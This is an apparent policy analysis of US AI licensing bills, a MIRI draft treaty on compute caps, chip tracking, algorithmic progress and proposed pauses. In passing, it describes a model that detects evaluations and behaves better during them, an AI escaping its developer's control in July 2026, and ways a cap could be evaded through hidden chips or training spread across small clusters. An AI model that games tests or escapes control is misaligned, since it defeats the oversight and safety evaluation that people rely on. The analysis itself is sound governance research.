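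The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act deal with this differently. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, whose salaries don't depend on keeping a developer as a client. These evaluators may also have access to classified intelligence and the government's weapons specialists. Khan warns that evaluators could use these resources only with security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't exist in usable form. The government would also have to compete with AI companies for staff.

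IVOs could probably pay more and hire faster, but they would work for the companies they assess. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, roughly five companies are large enough to need one. If three IVOs shared five customers, at least one IVO would have only one customer, and would risk all its income from this work by giving that customer a bad report. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this problem, because the bill would require IVOs to disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the IVO market and its independence.

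Khan thinks a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are so few companies to examine. That seems right about speed, provided Congress pays for the staff, but public evaluators can also lose their independence when they are short of staff. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Jayapal's charter system would cover the whole industry, so it would need far more examiners than any scheme confined to five companies.

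### What tests can reveal

A licence is only useful if the tests behind it can detect danger. Testing is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. If evaluators get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have proved it can, but if they fail, the model may be unable to or they may have asked in the wrong way.

Rare failures are difficult for a statistical reason. If a model behaves dangerously in a share r of cases, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

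(1 − r)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives r of about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, evaluators could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a model used 100 million times a day could fail up to about 30,000 times a day. Most of these failures might be harmless, but an attacker needs only a few harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't hold for a model that detects tests and behaves better during them.

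Evaluators also lack agreed methods, according to Khan, even for measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

Evaluators might judge a model safe mainly because its abilities are limited, without much confidence in its safeguards. An authority could reasonably license that model, but the same reasoning would stop working for a more capable successor. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs the harder task of weighing a model's benefits against the probability and size of a catastrophe, and no accepted method exists for estimating that probability. Licensing can still help, because evaluators can detect many known dangers and an examination forces a company to write down its evidence. But approval would show only that evaluators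 had not found a problem using the methods available at the time.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

Nobody can examine every AI model, so most drafts use a coverage threshold. The FRONTIER Act has three levels. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Once a developer and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and taken in more than $50 million in revenue, they must publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit and register with the government. They must retain an IVO once their spending reaches $10 billion and their revenue exceeds $5 billion.

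The July bill fixed one gap in the June draft. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. A well-funded company with no product could have trained the most capable model in the world without having to report to the government. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under the July text, such a company would have to publish transparency reports if it trained a large enough model. It would still be exempt from the audit and the IVO, because the higher levels require both the revenue and the spending.

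The sponsors' summary describes a power to increase the thresholds to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Under the bill, officials could not lower them. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the amounts of compute, revenue and spending, and must consider every two years whether an increase is warranted. Oddly, the Under Secretary must also take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which would normally be a reason to lower the threshold.

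Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model in 2028 with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for frontier models. The developer would not have to report incidents or meet any other obligation under the Act. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order under the Act, since these orders apply only to frontier models. Congress would have to change the law while the model was already in use. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on the answers of another company's larger model, because the bill doesn't expressly count the compute used to train the larger one.

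The one-way power is defensible because it stops officials from gradually extending the law to small companies and universities. The newest dangerous abilities will also probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which might give regulators a year or two to learn about a danger before models trained with less compute catch up. But the assumption that compute identifies the dangerous models could fail, and the bill would leave officials no way to respond. A clear sign of failure would be a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations that matches an ability for which officials had restricted a larger model.

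### Building the agency in time

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, and by then the leading companies would probably have replaced their models several times. The outline is also unfinished. In November, Representative Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

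The FRONTIER Act's deadlines look faster. The government would have 180 days to write rules for IVOs and for safety frameworks, and large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year. But in one respect, the July bill made the scheme harder to start than the June draft did. In the June draft, the director of CAISI, which already exists, would have licensed the IVOs. The July text gives the job to an Under Secretary for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The Secretary of Commerce would have to appoint this official, who would then have to hire staff, consult the public and issue several sets of rules within six months.

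Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ...". Audits need certified assessors, assessors need agreed methods, and the methods need definitions of what they measure. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these methods later with the companies it will evaluate.

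A law can pass long before the system needed to carry it out exists. In 2022, Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents they must report. AI regulators would have to define incidents involving a technology that changes much faster.

Khan is most worried that Congress would carry out the easy parts first. Congress can cancel state laws with one clause, but building an evaluation system takes years. If it did both in the same bill, companies could spend those years under neither state nor federal rules. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by letting states adopt stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations targets laws like California's SB 53, which is already in force. If the ban took effect as soon as the bill became law, the public could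 lose some state protections a year before the federal frameworks were due.

### Waiting for a decision

Companies also have to stay in business while evaluators work. A developer that spends $10 billion over 36 months spends about $280 million a month. If a licence then takes six months, the developer will spend about $1.7 billion more at that rate before it earns anything from the new model. A company with older models to sell can probably manage this if its investors are patient, but a new company with only one model may not.

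The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash. Boeing survived by borrowing heavily, and airlines had few other manufacturers to buy from. An AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor in days. After an investment crash, lenders might also refuse to fund a company through a long wait, and a company close to bankruptcy would have a strong incentive to cut the safety staff preparing its application.

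A company waiting for a release license can still train its next model, but the wait leaves it less money to do so, even though no rule limits its pace. People who want slower development may welcome this. But the slowdown would be an accidental result of understaffing, and it would most affect the companies with the least money, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

### Prior restraint and protection for incumbents

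Civil libertarians object that licensing is a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech until an official approves it. American courts treat such rules with great suspicion. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. It held that the source code was speech and the licensing system unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the question.

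Supporters of licensing reply that a frontier model is closer to an aircraft or a drug than to a book. People don't read a model's weights to learn the author's opinions, and governments routinely test dangerous products before sale. This argument is stronger when a company sells access to a model on its own servers than when a researcher wants to publish a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the dispute by licensing the IVOs rather than the models.

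Even if courts treated models as speech, some licensing might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and went promptly to a judge. An AI authority might be able to meet similar conditions if it had enough staff, but not if it had a year's backlog. A crisis that overwhelmed the evaluators would therefore also weaken the law's defence in court.

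The practical alternative may be a licensing system without published rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's voluntary framework as such a system. Companies have to guess at a secret standard, so they can't challenge it as they could a published one.

The other common objection is that licensing protects companies that are already large. To use invented numbers, a $20 million assessment would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 2 per cent of a $1 billion one. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the point where a startup tries to reach the frontier. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress before 2025 already included a warning that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

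The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer the objection that licensing favors incumbents by setting requirements according to a developer's size (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Only the richest companies would pay for an IVO, so incumbents would carry most of the cost. That is a good answer for this bill, but it makes the problem of cheap dangerous models worse. A threshold high enough to exempt every startup will also exempt a startup with a dangerous model, so a drafter has to decide whether it would do more harm to burden safe startups or to exempt a dangerous one.

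### Licensing during a crisis

An emergency would increase the number of cases and take away the people who decide them. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 30 applications a year and has six teams that can each finish six a year. After an AI system causes a disaster, officials order the agency to re-examine older models that may share the same flaw, which raises the caseload to 60 a year. Three of the teams leave to investigate the disaster, so the agency can finish only 18 cases a year. After six months it has a backlog of 21, and a company that applies that day will wait 14 months for its case to reach the front of the queue.

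More money would not help much at first, since new evaluators need training and often security clearances. In an AI-assisted biological attack, the government would want its few biosecurity specialists to work on the outbreak, but they are also best able to judge whether other models could help the next attacker. IVOs would employ some staff whom the government could not reassign, but developers would be trying to hire the same people to repair their models.

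A crisis also threatens the IVOs' licences. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This incentive is sensible in ordinary times. But suppose one IVO assesses three of the five largest developers, and a model from one of them causes a disaster that the IVO did not foresee. The government would have to revoke that IVO's licence just when it most wanted to know whether the three developers' models were safe.

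All the IVOs could lose their licences for the same reason. The bill also requires revocation when new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete, and a disaster of a kind nobody had tested for might show that every IVO's methods were obsolete. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels before revoking licences, which would allow some delay. The text setting out the grounds for revocation has no provision for temporarily replacing an IVO.

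In an emergency, evaluators would find it harder to stay independent. After a disaster, refusing a licence is the safe choice for an official's career, even if the model would help defend against further attacks. If a rival state had taken the lead, evaluators would be under pressure to approve models, and officials might call a cautious evaluator a threat to national security. Government evaluators would be more exposed to this pressure than private ones, because they work for the administration that wants a particular decision. An investment crash would be a greater threat to IVOs, since losing a single customer could put them out of business.

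## What do compute caps assume about the supply of chips?

A compute cap would ban every training run above a fixed number of operations, so officials would not have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, as they would under licensing. But they would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what each large group of them is doing.

The idea is older than MIRI's draft treaty. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a treaty text that would have banned training above 10²⁴ operations, regulated it above 10²¹, and required a review of the upper limit at least once a year. An earlier version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have created a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority. The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,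 November 2025), replaced this with a council that would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Both versions set the same limits on training.

### The limits on training

| Kind of training | Operations | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |
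| Any other run | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run | Below 10²² | No approval needed |

The cap of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the figure the FRONTIER Act would use to define a frontier model. Developers passed the cap long ago. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶. Under the cap, people could keep using these older models, but nobody could retrain them heavily. MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low to allow for better methods.

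A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The agreement's technical body could demand copies of the partly trained model or order a halt. It could also allow exceptions, including for runs above the cap, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

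### Registering chips and controlling production

Article V of the draft applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every such group on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

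The figure of 16 comes from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume efficient low-precision arithmetic, with which an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs easily, but could not reach the ban quickly.

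Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This would cover memory as well as packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit the world's annual output, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the agreement.

Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the registered chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. With the methods of 2025, training requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could largely limit a data centre to running models. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

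The weak point is undeclared sites. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus. With only two members on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each side's intelligence services to fill much of this gap.

### An industry with few suppliers

Article VI depends on only a few firms being able to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in 2025, and thought that only two or three of its plants could run the process used for most AI chips. ASML had no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and SK Hynix supplied more of the fast memory used in AI chips than Samsung and Micron combined.

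Memory has since become scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). This helps inspectors at first, since long contracts with three suppliers leave good records. But a shortage also makes a new memory plant more profitable for anyone who can build one, and the Chinese company CXMT has been trying to enter this market.

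China's output is already hard to measure. In June 2025 Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Each of these chips is somewhat slower than an H100, so the totals are small beside Nvidia's. Still, the second informed estimate for 2025 was about 50% higher than the first, and an inspector under Article VI would need a much more accurate count.

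MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposals depend on the chip industry. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists what could make a cap unworkable, including untracked chips, government stockpiles, the spread of chip factories, training across many small sites, better methods, and war between the United States and China. It calls the concentrated supply chain an asset that governments should protect, mainly by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. This seems sensible, though restrictions on the chips themselves undermine that goal by giving China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

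### Finding the chips that already exist

Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that this total had been doubling about every seven months.

Under the search plan in the draft's appendix, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, because these need large buildings and power lines that satellites can see. They would find clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, as investigators worked through sales records and interviewed technicians. Since most of the world's AI chips are in a few large data centres, the search would find the majority of them quickly. Article V gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s, but the appendix allows two years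 for those between 16 and 100, which are harder to find.

Governments could find almost every chip and still leave enough hidden to break a compute cap. If they found 99 per cent of 15 million chips, they would miss 150,000. Anyone who gathered those in one place would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in under two hours and 10²⁶ in about eight days. Few people could gather that many chips unnoticed, but a state might.

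Many chips are already outside the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of these chips, or one per cent of the lower figure, would together perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

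Even if both of them are right, the testimony weakens the case for a register. Sales records show the first buyer, but a manufacturer that follows every rule can lose track of its chips at the first resale. Barnett proposes requiring new chips to report their location in order to work. That could help with future chips, but today's chips have no such mechanism, and their owners could refuse an update that added one.

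### Training on many small clusters

A cap on large clusters also assumes that nobody can train a capable model on small ones. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, eight such clusters would take about three months, provided they can share the work without losing much efficiency. The 128 chips would have cost about $4 million in 2025. This would be illegal, since Article II counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But each site would look like a permitted one to a visitor, and it would not be detectable by satellite.

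Real networks lose some efficiency, but even if half the work were wasted, 16 clusters could do the training for about $8 million. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for training across distant sites. He suggests limiting the memory in unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training would cause, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it. The draft would ban further research on these methods, but those already published would remain available.

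### A Taiwan blockade

Governments might consider adopting the draft after China has blockaded Taiwan. TSMC would then lose access to its customers, imported fuel and materials, so most production of advanced AI chips would stop within weeks or months. Factories elsewhere could not make up the loss. TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging at the time. SK Hynix and Samsung could keep making memory, but there would be few processors to attach it to.

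This would forcibly limit the annual output of chips, which the council could also limit by vote under Article VI. It could slow AI development even without a cap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and developers could not keep that up for long without new hardware.

They could keep it up for a while, though, by taking chips from other work. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 30,000 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of an installed base of 15 million, could do a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A government that took control of a fifth of those 15 million chips, and managed to connect them, could do a run of about 10²⁸ operations in the same time, which is 10,000 times the cap in MIRI's draft. The blockade would limit the total number of chips in the world without limiting the size of any one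 training run.

A halt in chip production would also make existing chips harder to register. Demand was already outstripping supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a halt would make every working chip much more valuable. The draft would let governments pay owners to bring their chips into declared facilities, but they would have to pay far more. Smuggling chips and repairing broken ones would also become more profitable. Armies would want chips too, and would be very unlikely to tell the other side's inspectors where a military data centre is.

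The war would also affect inspections. The draft treats Taiwan mainly as a diplomatic problem. Taiwan belongs to no nuclear treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for its chip factories. A blockade might prevent inspectors from reaching those factories. The council's two members would be close to war, and Barnett grants that open fighting between them would rule out even basic diplomacy.

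New chips are easy to track because few factories make them, but over several years a blockade could change that. Governments that had lost their supply would spend heavily on factories at home, and ASML would come under pressure to equip them. These factories would take years to build, so inspectors would still have few sites to watch at first. But the new plants would belong to governments wary of relying on other countries, and those governments might not welcome a foreign inspector with the power to stop production. China would start with an advantage because SMIC already makes Huawei's chips on the mainland, although its factories also need imported equipment and parts.

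The draft assumes, without saying so, that the chip industry will still be working in roughly its present form when governments adopt the cap. The cap depends on this more for tracking chips than for supplying them.

### An AI incident that leaves the factories working

If an AI system caused the crisis instead, for example by escaping its developer's control, TSMC would go on making chips. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the installed base would grow by almost half during the 120 days governments have to complete the register. Inspectors would face more chips than in a blockade, but would know more about them, because most of the new chips would come from a few factories and go to large data centres whose owners want to stay in business.

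Each of the draft's assumptions about supply would therefore be more likely to hold. Sales records would be intact, and companies would have less reason to hide chips they could replace. Frightened governments might agree to inspections they had refused before, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect after a visible disaster.

A cap could not deal with the model that caused the incident, because that model would already exist and the limits apply to training. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem, since training leaves many copies on many chips and no government could prove to another that it had erased them all. He adds that the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A model of that size fits on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Article V would leave unregistered.

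So the cap would suit an incident that made governments fear future models better than one in which the dangerous model had already spread. After the July 2026 escape, it would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor but left the company's existing models legal to run.

### How a fixed cap weakens

Even if governments found every chip, a fixed cap would permit more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. After t years, a cap of F operations allows a model that would have needed

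F × gᵗ

operations at the start. With F = 10²⁴, g = 3 and t = 3, the result is about 2.7 × 10²⁵. Someone who obeyed the cap in the third year could build what would have taken 27 times the legal limit when the agreement began. The 2023 and 2025 treaty drafts both set their ban at 10²⁴, and at g = 3 the same number was about nine times more permissive by the time MIRI used it.

Scher and colleagues take their value of 3 for g from a 2024 study. More recent estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10 from a direct comparison of models, but calls the method "quite unreliable", with results from 2 to 400. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy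 of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed.

The highest of these central estimates comes from MIRI itself. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. Models of this kind often learn from the answers of stronger ones, so the figure probably overstates how fast researchers advance the frontier. It is more relevant to a cap, because every new model under the cap would be catching up with older and larger ones.

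| Value of g | Whose estimate | What a cap of 10²⁴ allows after 3 years | Years until the cap allows what took 10²⁶ at the start | Years until 16 H100s, running for a year, can match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, for catching up | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 | 1.3 |

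The last column is more worrying because nobody would have to register the cluster it describes. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ operations. After 2.3 years at g = 10, that would be enough to reproduce a model that originally needed 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed cap would still achieve something. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year from 10²⁶, the largest uncapped run after three years would use 12,500 times as much compute as the cap allows. That ratio doesn't depend on g, provided methods improve equally fast with and without the cap. A cap that lasts four years also gives safety researchers that much extra time.

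### Would methods improve as fast under a cap?

The formula assumes that a cap does not affect g, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs at different scales and finds that the biggest improvements raise efficiency much more in large training runs. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using more compute with a few good ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without this growth in compute.

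If that is correct, a cap would hold down both compute and g, and the table above is too pessimistic. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the trend from there to 10²³ is an extrapolation. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mostly to better data. A cap would not stop anyone from improving data, and existing large models are good at generating it.

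The most direct recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

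Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on scores from a combined set of benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

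METR measured the speed of improvement rather than g, but its figures can be roughly converted. Suppose that compute grew fivefold a year before the acceleration and g was 3, for a combined yearly factor of 15. If benchmark scores rise in step with the logarithm of the product of the two, progress at 1.9 times the old speed would mean a yearly factor of 15^1.9, or about 170. If compute still grew only fivefold, g would have risen from 3 to about 34. The more cautious figure of 1.4 gives a g of about 9. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumption about scores, but they would shorten the life of a fixed cap to between one and a little over two years.

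The acceleration may also continue. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a milder case, where g is 3 in the first year and its logarithm doubles each year, g would be 9 in the second year and 81 in the third. After three years, the cap of 10²⁴ would allow what took 2.2 × 10²⁷ at the start, about 80 times more than with a constant g of 3.

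### Falling thresholds and limits on research

Scher and colleagues foresaw that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. Under their draft, officials could lower the thresholds, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow, and governments would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A real strength of the draft is that Article XIII would let officials test new models to see what a given amount of compute now produces, instead of guessing at g. But either the United States or China could use its veto to restore the old limit after a month, perhaps during a quarrel about something else.

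A bigger problem is that, to keep the same level of safety, governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, a limit of 16 H100s falls to a single chip in two and a half years. At g = 10, it takes 14 months. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments ever to register individual H100s, and they doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers. Yet an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so at g = 3 the limit would reach home computers one or two years later. Lowering the thresholds can therefore extend the life of a cap, but cannot preserve it unless methods also improve more slowly.

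The cap therefore depends on the research limits. Article VIII would restrict work on more efficient training, distributed training, and better AI chips. To enforce it, governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Even partial success would help. If the limits cut g from 3 to about 1.7, halving its logarithm, it would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2 before training within the cap could achieve what took 10²⁶ operations at the start.

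The plan assumes that people do the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, and that detecting the training of a new model is far easier than checking what an old one is being used for. METR's assessment is a sign that this assumption is failing. If AI already accounts for most of the acceleration at one company, interviews with 5,000 people will miss a growing share of the work. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate research, and he considers a model dangerous if it substantially helps to develop dangerous successors.

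There is still a good argument that the limits would slow AI research. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and inspectors would be watching nearly all the large clusters. A hidden group with a copy of a strong model and 16 H100s could generate many ideas but test few of them at scale. How much this matters depends on whether large experiments are necessary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves that question open above 10¹⁸ operations.

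California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act limits compute for recursive self-improvement. To enforce that limit, regulators would need to distinguish such research from ordinary programming done on the same chips, often by the same model. MIRI's inspectors would need to make the same distinction, and under Article VII they are to have the chips switched off if they can't. A cap on training would then also shut down the AI services it was designed to leave running.

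## What do pauses assume about the economy?

Developers can keep working below a compute cap, but a pause stops some of their work altogether. They still have to pay staff and lenders during the pause, and the cost could be trivial or enormous, depending on which work stops and for how long.

### What stops, for how long, and who decides

One of the narrowest proposals comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model, and its researchers could keep using the previous one. Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI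 first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is still not satisfied with its security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

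Other proposals would stop progress at a certain level of ability. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the memo as requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The SAFE AI Act outline would also limit capability growth. If a pause ends only when researchers have solved a safety problem, nobody can tell a lender when it will end.

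California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would restrict only research on recursive self-improvement. Laboratories that reached its limit could move their chips to other work, so fewer chips would sit idle than under a ban on training.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 goes much further and would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

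*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from the same month, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It does not ask for a pause. Its 1,386 signatories work at frontier AI companies and include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They write that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

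| Proposal | What would stop | How long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every frontier company | 60 to 90 days at first | A government agency |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Capability growth beyond set bounds | Text still to come | Text still to come |
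| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Self-improvement research above a set share of compute | While the cap is in force | State of California |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Development of superintelligence | Until 2040 | Governments, by agreement |
| Sanders's bill | Development of superintelligence | Until Congress changes the law | Congress |

### How a six-week delay becomes two or three days

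The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from a computer model of a feedback loop in which human researchers and AI systems use chips to run experiments and find better training methods. Those methods, together with more computing power, produce a more capable AI system, which then does more of the research.

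Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. The company mainly loses the extra speed that the new model would have given its researchers, and when training does start, they can use whatever they have learned in the meantime. A simplified calculation shows why the loss is small. If a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does, getting it D days late costs about

D × (1 − 1/k)

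days of progress. With a delay of 42 days, a loss of 2.5 days corresponds to a k of about 1.06, or a new model that speeds up research by 6 per cent.

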